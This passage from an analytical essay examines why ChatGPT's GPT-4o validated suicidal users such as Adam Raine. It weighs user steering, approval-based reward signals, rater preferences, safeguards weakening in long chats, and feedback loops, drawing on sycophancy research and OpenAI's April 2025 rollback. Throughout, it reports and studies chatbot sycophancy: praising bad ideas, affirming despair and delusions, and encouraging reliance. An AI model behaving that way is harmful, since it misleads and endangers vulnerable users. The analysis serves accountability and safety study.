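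OpenAI's wording can make this harder to see. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* criticizes the company for saying that ChatGPT can "recognize" distress and "respond with empathy", as though it were a person. A person who didn't object to a friend's despair would have let the friend down, but with a language model it is more useful to ask how much the despair in the conversation changed the probabilities of its responses, and how much its training allowed them to change.

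### Transcripts chosen because they ended badly

A second argument for the steering explanation is that the chats in the Raine case can't show how ChatGPT usually behaves. The Raines found them by searching their son's devices after he died, and they say, probably correctly, that OpenAI's part in his death would otherwise have stayed hidden. Because the death prompted the search, lawyers would not have seen a conversation in which another teenager wrote the same things, got a sensible reply and went to wake his mother.

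Suppose two chatbots each have a million users who confide suicidal thoughts in a year. One affirms the despair of one user in ten and the other of one in ten thousand, so the first fails 100,000 people and the second fails 100. If lawyers filed the ten worst cases against each company, the public would read twenty equally terrible transcripts and could not tell that one product failed users a thousand times as often. More lawsuits don't solve the problem, because those cases are selected in the same way. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against OpenAI, a number compatible with either failure rate.

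Selecting cases by outcome also tends to favor people who wrote a great deal. If each reply independently has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one harmful reply in a thousand, a user like Raine, receiving 300 replies a day, would have a 26 percent chance of getting a harmful one in a single day and a 95 percent chance within ten days. But independent failures would be scattered among good replies, whereas the Raines describe harmful replies that built on one another over weeks. If they describe the chats fairly, something was pushing many replies in the same direction, and the conversation itself is an obvious candidate.

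The Washington Post also cautioned that the public had seen only parts of the chats and that the family's lawyers had supplied the analysis of Raine's account (quoted in Currier, 2025). OpenAI selects its evidence too, since a count of referrals includes only the lines that reflect well on the company.

To estimate how a model usually behaves, researchers have to choose the prompts before they know the answers. Fortune reported in August 2025 that a group led by Ryan McBain did this with 30 questions about suicide, which psychiatrists and clinical psychologists helped sort by risk. The three chatbots the group tested regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions but were less consistent on slightly more indirect ones. Choosing the questions in advance avoids selecting cases by their outcome, but it doesn't reproduce the months of earlier conversation in which, under the steering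 explanation, users led the chatbot to validate suicidal thinking.

The lawsuits' transcripts, if genuine, still prove that ChatGPT could produce such replies, and a rare failure can harm many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. The selection problem doesn't support the steering explanation either, because conversations that went badly can't show whether only persistent users get bad replies or everyone does.

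### Part of the cause, or all of it

The claim that users steered the chatbot can mean only that their messages contributed to its replies. In its stronger form, it means that their messages alone explain those replies, so any capable chatbot would have answered Raine in much the same way, whatever its developer had rewarded in training.

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts the modest claim, sometimes without meaning to. OpenAI implies it by saying that its safeguards weaken in long exchanges. The Raines' lawyers reject the company's attempt to shift the blame, but one of them, J. Eli Wade-Scott, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said." Taken literally, that describes a chatbot that is very easy to steer, because if a model agrees with everything, the user decides what it says. A user's words have more influence over a sycophantic model's replies,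 so evidence that Raine steered ChatGPT doesn't count against the engagement explanation and may be what we should expect if that explanation is right.

Clear proponents of the strong claim are harder to find. OpenAI comes closest with the phrase "in whole or in part" in its legal filing, which news outlets were still quoting in 2026, including Hindustan Times in *From murders to suicides*. But the phrase refers to the harm, not the chatbot's words, and a defendant has good reason to plead as broadly as it can. In the passages reporters have quoted, OpenAI does not claim that a differently trained model would have replied the same way.

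Outside court, OpenAI has responded differently. Its response to the eight states' suits in October 2026, as quoted by Newsroom America, mentions parental controls, break reminders and protections in its models for younger users, but not misuse. On the day it filed its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI also wrote that it was continuing to improve ChatGPT's training to recognize and respond to distress, which suggests that training makes a difference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, one of the company's developers had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned," a description that places at least some of the fault in the model.

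The strong claim is still worth testing because it clearly predicts that differently trained models should respond alike to the same user. In the bicycle example, both chatbots would have to go from about 80 percent to about 30. If one model affirms a user's despair and another, given the same messages, doesn't, the strong claim is false. If a wide range of models affirm it at similar rates, the engagement explanation becomes doubtful, unless their developers all rewarded much the same thing. The modest claim predicts differences between models and also between users of the same model.

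It is hard to test two models with the same user, because a person's next message depends on the last reply. If researchers give another model Raine's messages along with GPT-4o's replies, the new model has to continue a conversation that GPT-4o helped to write, and may look worse than it is. If they remove those replies, Raine's messages respond to text that is no longer there. Comparisons between models therefore tend to use a fixed script or a simulated user, and neither can be talked out of something in quite the way a boy can.

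## Explanations that need neither an engagement target nor a manipulative user

A chatbot could affirm a user's despair even if its developer had never tracked how often users return and the user had never tried to get around a safeguard. The people paid to rate answers may also like agreement. Safety training may become less effective as a conversation gets longer. A gloomy user and an agreeable chatbot may each make the other's messages bleaker than they would have been otherwise. Any of these could replace the engagement explanation or add to it, and they don't all explain the same behavior.

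### Paid raters also like agreement

Many developers train chatbots partly on the judgments of paid raters, who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to build a preference model, which predicts which answer a rater would pick, and uses its scores as a reward signal when training the chatbot. The raters have no stake in whether users return.

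In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied what such raters reward. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and worked out which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also rewarded truthfulness.

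The same researchers found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, on four kinds of task. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions. The researchers also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the preference model behind Claude 2. A persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers were also less reliable on harder misconceptions, even though they were judging someone else's mistake and had no pride to protect.

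A developer who doesn't care about retention and just pays people to pick the better of two answers could therefore end up with a sycophantic chatbot.

Newer work by researchers at Meta makes this less likely as a general account. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) pointed out that agreement is often right, and separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that didn't. They calculated a margin for each of three sets of human judgments. The margin is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one. The three sets were Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers to their own prompts; HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers play the part of the user; and Community Alignment, which comes from annotators in five countries.

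| Margin in favor of validation, in percentage points | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and much of it concerns claims that were correct. The differences between the columns matter more. When a moral claim was wrong, website users still clearly preferred validation, while crowdworkers barely did. As the stakes rose, the users' preference grew and the crowdworkers' shrank. This fits the engagement explanation fairly well, because these users, Chatbot Arena's voters, are the group most like the people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT. But the three groups also judged different prompts and different models, so the comparison doesn't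 isolate the effect of who was rating.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer a conjecture that could explain such a gap. People who rate answers to their own prompts are likely to share any mistake in the prompt, so their ratings should favor agreement more than a stranger's would. If this is right, thumbs-up clicks are a riskier reward signal than paid ratings, because they always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

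None of these figures is about suicide. The closest category is unsupported claims people make about themselves, which would include someone's belief that he is worthless. The Community Alignment annotators penalized validation of such claims by 7.7 points. The other two datasets had too few examples to measure this, so there is no figure for ordinary users in the category where it would be most useful.

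### How training enlarges a small preference

A weak preference among raters can still produce a strong habit. Shapira and colleagues analyze the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer raises the reward while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. The ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y))

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β measures how strongly the developer optimizes for reward. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores g points more than every correcting one, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βg).

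Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55 times in 100. In the usual kind of preference model, that corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With this same slight preference, a chatbot that initially agreed in 20 percent of its answers would agree in 23 percent after training with β = 1, in 41 percent with β = 5 and in 65 percent with β = 10.

By the same formula, harder training makes the model less sycophantic if raters slightly prefer correction. Shapira and colleagues checked this with publicly available preference models and questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question, and agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring answer from ever larger batches increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced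 it on the others. An average over all topics is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. For a suicidal user, the effect depends on whether agreement or gentle disagreement scores higher when someone says that life is hopeless. These tests used factual questions, so they didn't measure that.

Developers can get a similar result without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, such as empathy and social harmony, that they expected to reward agreement. They had a language model write grading rules for these values, then trained a small Llama model on grades that another model gave under those rules. The rule for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. Models trained to favor the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test answers, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on rules that favored the opposite. The gap was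 widest for supportiveness, at 6 points. Randomly chosen values had mixed effects. A well-meant grading rule can therefore make a model sycophantic, though the study did not measure how often this happens in commercial training.

### What models learn before anyone rates them

Some agreement with users seems to come from pre-training, before any reward-based training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) as finding that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. It also cites a researcher writing as nostalgebraist, who repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. Sharma and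 colleagues found that sycophancy was present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of it then increased.

Yao and colleagues think these studies disagreed because they measured two different behaviors. They used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of openly available models from five families, at successive stages of training. When a prompt contained someone's claim about the answer, every base model shifted toward the claim, and shifted more when it came from a professor than from a stranger with a poor record. Later training changed the size of these effects but mostly kept their order. When the user objected to an answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answers, but every trained version changed its answer more often than its base did. The released models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the questions they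 were least confident about.

The models began to give in at different training stages depending on the family. The Tülu 3 models gave in most just after supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was used, and preference training then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. Both families come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, which is some evidence that the problem can arise without a developer having a commercial interest in retaining users.

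The study also explains why a low rate of agreement can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts its preference by more than the lead its first choice has. If a claim shifts preferences by 2, a model with a lead of 1 will switch and a model with a lead of 4 won't, even though the claim moved both equally. Training made the models' leads much larger, so they switched less often in single prompts but were no less open to influence. The question of whether life is worth living has no lettered answer, and a model's lead on it probably depends heavily on its safety training.

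A despairing user may make claims, such as "Nothing will ever get better," and object to suggestions, as in "I don't want to talk to my parents." On these findings, pre-training would tend to make a chatbot affirm the claim, and later training would tend to make it stop recommending help once the user has turned it down. The findings don't predict active discouragement. When Adam Raine said he felt close to his brother, a chatbot that merely tended not to disagree would have said it was glad. The experiments were also quite unlike his chats, since they used small models, lettered answers and at most two turns.

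This account overlaps with the engagement explanation, because a rater's choice and a user's thumbs-up are both forms of approval. The two explanations differ on how much the commercial signals matter. If ordinary ratings are enough to make a model sycophantic, a company that stopped training on users' clicks would still have a sycophantic model. However, OpenAI said that its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy until the April 2025 update weakened that signal, so ordinary training doesn't always push toward agreement. Experiments that train models on users' own feedback more directly test how much the clicks add.

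### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety training may degrade in long exchanges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks its safeguards. OpenAI was also trying to make the protection carry over from one chat to the next. It acknowledged that the separate programs that block dangerous content sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. The statement includes no failure rates and doesn't explain why length should matter.

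There are several plausible reasons. Models behave most predictably on text that resembles their training data, and developers have tended to test safety on short, artificial conversations, whereas real ones can go on for days. Warning signs can also be subtle and spread across messages, as OpenAI later noted, so no single message looks alarming. Earlier text can also lose influence as more text follows it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points when it came directly before the question, but by only 3.9 points when about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated science and mathematics separated them. An instruction to take care with suicidal users might lose influence in the same way, although they didn't test one.

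The best-known numbers are the two scores for GPT-4o that the Raines cite, 100 percent on single prompts and 73.5 percent over several turns. They come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a public account of the model's safety tests. For these scores, a grading model checked whether the chatbot's own output was unsafe under OpenAI's policy. A reply that sadly agreed that life has no point might or might not count as unsafe. PPC Land, a marketing news site, incorrectly described the scores as rates of success at identifying self-harm content.

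The comparison is also harder to interpret than the complaint implies, because the 26.5-point drop combines the effects of longer and harder conversations. OpenAI says in the card that it designed the multi-turn set to be harder than the older one, with conversations representative of real use, and that lower scores are therefore to be expected. The drop does show that GPT-4o had serious failures on realistic conversations that the easier test missed, but it can't show that a safeguard working at the start of a conversation failed later.

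To separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content, researchers would have to send the same final message after a short conversation, a long neutral one and a long dark one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar test of agreement in general on 14 models, including GPT-4o. A long conversation about science and mathematics reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. A long conversation full of personal detail increased it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the details belonged to a different invented person. Length alone didn't make these models more agreeable, and personal content did so only slightly. The conversations were scripted and weren't about suicide, so the effect on self-harm safeguards could differ.

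Even if safeguards do weaken during a long chat, this explains only why nothing stopped a harmful reply, not why the model was inclined to write one. The account predicts that a model will affirm despair if it already tends to agree with users, and that it will discourage outside help only if it already tends to do that too. Those tendencies must come from something else, such as pre-training, raters' preferences or rewards for engagement. The account also predicts that harmful replies will be rare early in a chat and common late in it, which the sealed Raine transcripts could test. If ChatGPT affirmed Raine's despair within the first few messages of new chats, weakened safeguards would be a poor explanation, unless memory had carried over the earlier conversations.

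Engagement can add to the harm from weak safeguards, because when people use a product for hours, more of them reach the long conversations where its protections are least reliable. But if length itself is the problem, the remedy is to train and test on long conversations rather than change the reward signals. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has since claimed that an updated GPT-5 is more than 95 percent reliable in longer conversations, which suggests the company doesn't think safeguards inevitably weaken as conversations get longer.

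### A loop between user and chatbot

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar can happen between a vulnerable person and a chatbot. The person favors information that supports what they already believe, while the chatbot tends to agree and adapts to the conversation, so each message becomes evidence for the next. Two of the researchers say they have seen similar dynamics in British clinics among patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

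A hypothetical student whose friends have stopped answering his messages tells a chatbot that they must be tired of him. It replies that being ignored hurts and that his reaction makes sense, which validates his feeling but makes no claim about his friends. He reads the reply as confirmation, and in his second message he writes that they have been pushing him out for months. The chatbot's context now contains two complaints about his friends and nothing in their favor, and it answers that he deserves people who make room for him. By his third message he has spent the evening typing instead of calling anyone, so he has learned nothing new about his friends. He writes that only the chatbot understands him, and the most likely continuation is a reply that sounds as if it came from someone who understands him.

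The user wasn't trying to manipulate the chatbot, and the developer didn't necessarily want to keep him talking. If the chatbot had asked whether his friends had exams that week, it might have stopped the loop at the first turn.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, played a user who suspected that coworkers had left them out of a lunch, and another copy played the chatbot. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. More paranoia in one side's message predicted more in the other side's next message, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user.

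Multiplying the two gives the strength of one trip around the loop. A one-point rise in the user's paranoia comes back as about 0.17 of a point, so the effect would fade on its own. On a simple linear reading, the paranoia keeps growing only if each side also carries over at least about 60 percent of its previous level from one message to the next. That is plausible in someone already unwell, but a simulated user can't establish it. The researchers had also told the chatbot to adopt one of six manners, some of which reinforced paranoia, so they built part of the effect into the test. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative, and none of the simulated conversations was about suicide.

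Later work has developed the theory more than the evidence for it. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Yeung and colleagues, divides the path from harmless use to "AI psychosis" into four phases and, like Dohnány and colleagues, starts from the user's vulnerability. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer better evidence on the chatbot's part in the loop. The short profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the *folie à deux* simulations. The loop may therefore be much weaker with other models. OpenAI has said that memory, which gives ChatGPT a profile of this kind, worsens sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

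Of the accounts that don't need an engagement target, the loop comes closest to predicting both behaviors. Despair can build up between user and chatbot just as paranoia can. As the user grows attached and says so, the chatbot increasingly replies as his closest confidant would, and he sees fewer people who might disagree with it. Because the loop amplifies, it also allows for replies that go further than the user did, which agreement alone does not. It still fits the remark about Raine's brother imperfectly, because Raine had named two confidants and the loop doesn't explain why the reply left him with one. Dohnány and colleagues include replies that reinforce isolation among the habits chatbots bring to the loop, so they assume that behavior rather than derive it, and their simulation didn't measure it.

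The loop also requires a chatbot that tends to go along with the user, and training for approval or warmth is one way to produce that tendency. Dohnány and colleagues mention the commercial pressure to increase engagement, and they regard the extent to which a chatbot acts as a companion as partly a design choice. The loop conflicts with the engagement explanation only if differences between users play no part in that explanation. If the loop matters, the same model should behave well with most people and badly with a few, and opening a new chat with memory turned off should immediately improve its replies, even though the user's state hasn't changed.

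## What OpenAI trained, launched and withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, found within days that the model had become far too agreeable, and withdrew the update. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model while the people using it stayed the same, which is close to the comparison needed to choose between the explanations. The company published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer post describing its reward signals on 2 May. Both are the company's account of its own mistake, written within a week of it, but they are more direct evidence of what OpenAI rewarded than anything in the lawsuits.

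### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI presented the update as a modest improvement. It said GPT-4o would be better at deciding when to save memories, solve more science and mathematics problems, and be "more proactive" in guiding conversations.

Users noticed that ChatGPT praised bad ideas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it said a joke product was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Other replies were more worrying. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). It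 also wrote affirmations for someone pretending to have an eating disorder, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

Some of these users were baiting the chatbot, and people tend to share the strangest replies, so the screenshots have the same selection problem as the lawsuits' transcripts. OpenAI's description is better evidence because the company could see far more conversations and had no reason to exaggerate. In its 2 May post, OpenAI wrote that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions." Reinforcing a negative emotion doesn't always mean affirming despair, but it is the closest either post comes to the behavior described in the Raine complaint. The company added that such replies raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

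By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not working as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The same people were sending ChatGPT the same kinds of message that Wednesday and Saturday, but Saturday's replies were noticeably more agreeable. This is strong evidence that users' words alone don't decide how far a chatbot agrees with them. It is weaker evidence about suicidal users, because the complaints and OpenAI's posts mostly concern flattery and validation in general.

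Some of what users saw that weekend may have come from the model's system message rather than from rewards in training. Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had first gone out with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects," as Georgetown Law notes. OpenAI's two posts don't list that message among the causes. Sunday's new prompt worked, but that doesn't show how much the original one mattered, since a written instruction can also suppress a habit that came from training.

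### The causes OpenAI gave

In its first post, OpenAI said the problem arose because it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't properly considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

According to OpenAI's second post, the update combined several changes that the company had tested separately, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. To use the feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measures or how much weight either signal had.

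OpenAI defends the new signal as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A user can click thumbs-down because the chatbot got a recipe wrong or because it questioned something the user believes, and the click looks the same in both cases. Training on these clicks therefore teaches the model to avoid both mistakes and unwelcome disagreement, in proportions that depend on why users clicked.

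The other two changes, memory and fresher data, are harder to connect to sycophancy. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, perhaps because a model with notes on a user's opinions has more to agree with. OpenAI doesn't explain why fresher data would matter. Its list of changes ends with "among others," so there may be causes it hasn't named.

Joanne Jang, then head of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, answered questions on Reddit hours after the rollback. According to VentureBeat, she said that nobody had intended the flattery, and that it can result from trying to make a chatbot more usable if the team gives too much weight to reactions such as thumbs-up clicks. Earlier efforts to stop the models from making things up had made them hedge compulsively. On her account, staff could have produced sycophancy while correcting an over-cautious assistant, without trying to increase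 engagement. That is believable, and it matters for assigning blame. It matters less for explaining the chatbot's responses, because the reward has the same effect on the model whatever the staff intended.

### How a small change in weight can reverse the result

OpenAI's explanation is that a new signal diluted an old one. An invented example shows how little dilution this might take.

Suppose a user writes that nothing in his life will ever get better. A challenging reply says that this sounds exhausting, questions whether it is true, and asks whom he could call tonight. A validating reply says that his outlook makes sense and stops there. The primary signal gives the challenging reply 0.8 and the validating one 0.6. The approval signal, built from what users like, gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

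Challenging reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.8 − 0.5w

Validating reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The challenging reply wins by 0.70 to 0.66 when approval has 20 percent of the weight. The two replies tie at 25 percent, and the validating reply wins by 0.69 to 0.65 at 30 percent. This reversal happens even though nobody at the company has changed their mind about which reply is better and the primary signal still scores the challenging reply higher by the same margin.

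Training can turn this narrow margin into a large difference in behavior. Under the formula Shapira and colleagues analyze, with β at 20, a model that starts out equally likely to give either reply gives the validating one 31 percent of the time after training with the lower weight and 69 percent with the higher weight.

The same example can explain how changes that "looked beneficial individually" went wrong together. Suppose approval starts with 10 percent of the weight, and each of three changes favors validating replies as much as adding 6 percentage points to that weight would. One change raises the effective weight to 16 percent and any two raise it to 22 percent, both below the tipping point. All three raise it to 28 percent, which is above the tipping point. A company that tested the changes one at a time or in pairs would have seen the challenging reply win every time.

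OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, and the real system surely has more than two signals. One might be a safety signal that gives the validating reply a very low score whenever a user mentions suicide, in which case no plausible weight on approval would reverse the result. The example shows that the company's explanation is coherent, but only OpenAI has the scores needed to check whether it is correct for conversations about suicide.

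### How the update passed review

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, "generally looked good." They covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests required before deployment tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI had instructed the model not to be sycophantic in its own Model Spec. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot reflects the user's tone and views, but hadn't yet made that research part of its launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

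The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a malicious user could get help with something like an attack, so a model passed by refusing. A despairing user who writes that life is pointless hasn't asked for anything the model should refuse, and a model that passes these tests can still fail him by warmly agreeing. OpenAI also tests how its models answer questions about suicide, but the post gives no results for this update and doesn't say whether a bad result would have blocked its launch.

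The remaining check was the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and, on average, liked it. But OpenAI was checking the model against much the same thing it had trained the model on. If a reward for thumbs-up clicks teaches a model to please people in ways that harm them, a trial that counts those clicks will record the result as an improvement. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

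Averages also hide small groups. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 such people. If a new version made all 15 go from liking every answer to liking none, and each user counted equally, average approval would fall by only 0.15 percentage points. Average approval might well rise instead, because emotionally attached users may find the replies comforting.

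Users in the trial had liked the version that the public mocked after launch. This may be because people in a trial judge single answers, and a compliment that is pleasant once can become tiresome by the twentieth time, which would fit OpenAI's remark about how use develops over time. But the people who complained on X and Reddit aren't typical either, and VentureBeat reports that some users appreciated the more outgoing personality, so the backlash doesn't show that most users disliked being agreed with.

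Expert testing was the one check OpenAI had that caught the problem. Some testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to its numbers and launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model." It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.

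Georgetown Law partly blames earlier cuts to safety work, including the loss of nearly half of OpenAI's researchers working on the safety of advanced AI and a reported reduction in testing time that April. More time and staff might have produced a sycophancy test sooner. But it isn't clear they would have changed the decision to launch, because some testers noticed the problem before the launch and the company went ahead anyway.

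### What employees told the New York Times

Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published a fuller account of the launch, based largely on interviews with employees, some of them anonymous. Engineers had made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different recipe, and narrowed them down to a handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. A version that staff came to call HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

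Model Behavior then tried HH and told colleagues that it felt off, a member of the team said. The team found it too eager to keep the conversation going and over the top in how it validated users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI went with the performance metrics over the team's impressions, the reporters wrote.

Most of this matches OpenAI's own account, which also says that users liked the update, that some experts had doubts, and that the company based its decision on the users' reaction. According to the article, staff traced the problem after the rollback to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI gives the same diagnosis.

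The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. A Slack channel about sycophancy sounds much more explicit. The accounts could both be true if testers mentioned only tone in their formal reports while the team discussed sycophancy among themselves, and OpenAI admits it had discussed the risk "for a while." The dated messages from the channel would show what the people who approved the launch had been told.

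The two accounts also differ on retention. OpenAI's post mentions only unspecified "usage patterns," whereas the employees specifically mentioned daily return. If they are right, OpenAI chose this version partly because it brought people back, which would make retention a criterion for the launch but not a reward signal during training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarized the article as reporting that OpenAI optimized the chatbot specifically to raise interaction rates, and that management approved HH to put engagement metrics first. The article itself says that a series of updates increased usage, that return rates had become an important measure, and that HH did well on them. It doesn't say that anyone set out to make the model sycophantic so that people would return.

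Even so, choosing between versions can change a model considerably. Suppose a company chooses among five final versions that vary randomly in how agreeable they are and how many users return to them. The best of five on either measure is, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between return rate and agreeableness is 0.5, the version with the highest return rate will be about 1.16 × 0.5 = 0.58 standard deviations more agreeable than the average candidate. Over five updates, each built on the last winner and with the same spread, this would add up to nearly 3 standard deviations. A company could therefore end up with a very agreeable model without ever rewarding agreement, though the correlation of 0.5 is a guess and the true figure could be close to zero.

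In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study in which the heaviest users tended to have the worst outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, according to three employees, and the idea lapsed for months. The colleagues had a point, since the study showed only a correlation, but weak evidence can be enough to justify a precaution as simple as a break reminder.

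According to the article, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation that spring, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. This is hard to reconcile with the Raine family's statement that an automated system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, unless the system was scoring messages and nobody was using the scores. If so, OpenAI could have taken the flagged conversations from the A/B test and counted how often each version affirmed despair.

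### What OpenAI has not shown

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment," and that caution is justified. It changed several things at once, so the withdrawal alone can't show which of them caused the problem. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a version of the model with every combination of the changes, which for three changes means eight versions. If the four versions with the approval signal were all more sycophantic than the four without it, the signal would be the main cause. If only the version with all three changes was more sycophantic, the combination would be the cause. OpenAI tests its adjustments separately before merging them, so it may already have some of these versions, but neither post reports such a comparison. Outside researchers can vary the approval signal on its own only in models they train themselves.

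Even a complete set of eight versions would explain only sycophancy in general. To explain why a chatbot affirms despair, someone would have to send each version the same messages from a simulated suicidal user and grade the replies. Neither post reports such a test. OpenAI's reference to reinforcing negative emotions suggests that its staff saw something relevant in real conversations, but they haven't said how often it happened or how serious the emotions were.

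It is also unclear from the posts whether the update made ChatGPT discourage people from seeking outside help. OpenAI mentions emotional over-reliance as a risk of the behavior, but doesn't say that the update made ChatGPT disparage people's friends or present itself as the only one who understood. Flattery could encourage attachment without such remarks.

There is less evidence that OpenAI trained the model for retention than many accounts of the episode imply. OpenAI admits that it used approval as a reward signal. It has not admitted to rewarding the model for return visits during training, and the employees quoted in the article don't say that it did. The company still wanted growth and set a new target for daily users in October 2025, but that was a target for a product team, not a reward signal for the model.

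Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also asked who had approved the launch, which benchmarks the update had to pass and how its scores compared with those of earlier models. The comparison with earlier models would be the most valuable here, because it would show whether the April update was a sharp change or continued a months-long trend in GPT-4o.

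### The versions before and after

Adam Raine died 13 days before the update began to reach the public, so how useful it is as evidence about his chats depends on how similar the earlier versions were to it. OpenAI's release notes let readers match the versions with the dates his parents give.

| Update to GPT-4o | What OpenAI said about it | Raine's chats at the time, according to his parents |
|---|---|---|
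| 3 September 2024 | Better with uploaded files and at saving key parts of a conversation to memory | He begins using ChatGPT regularly that month |
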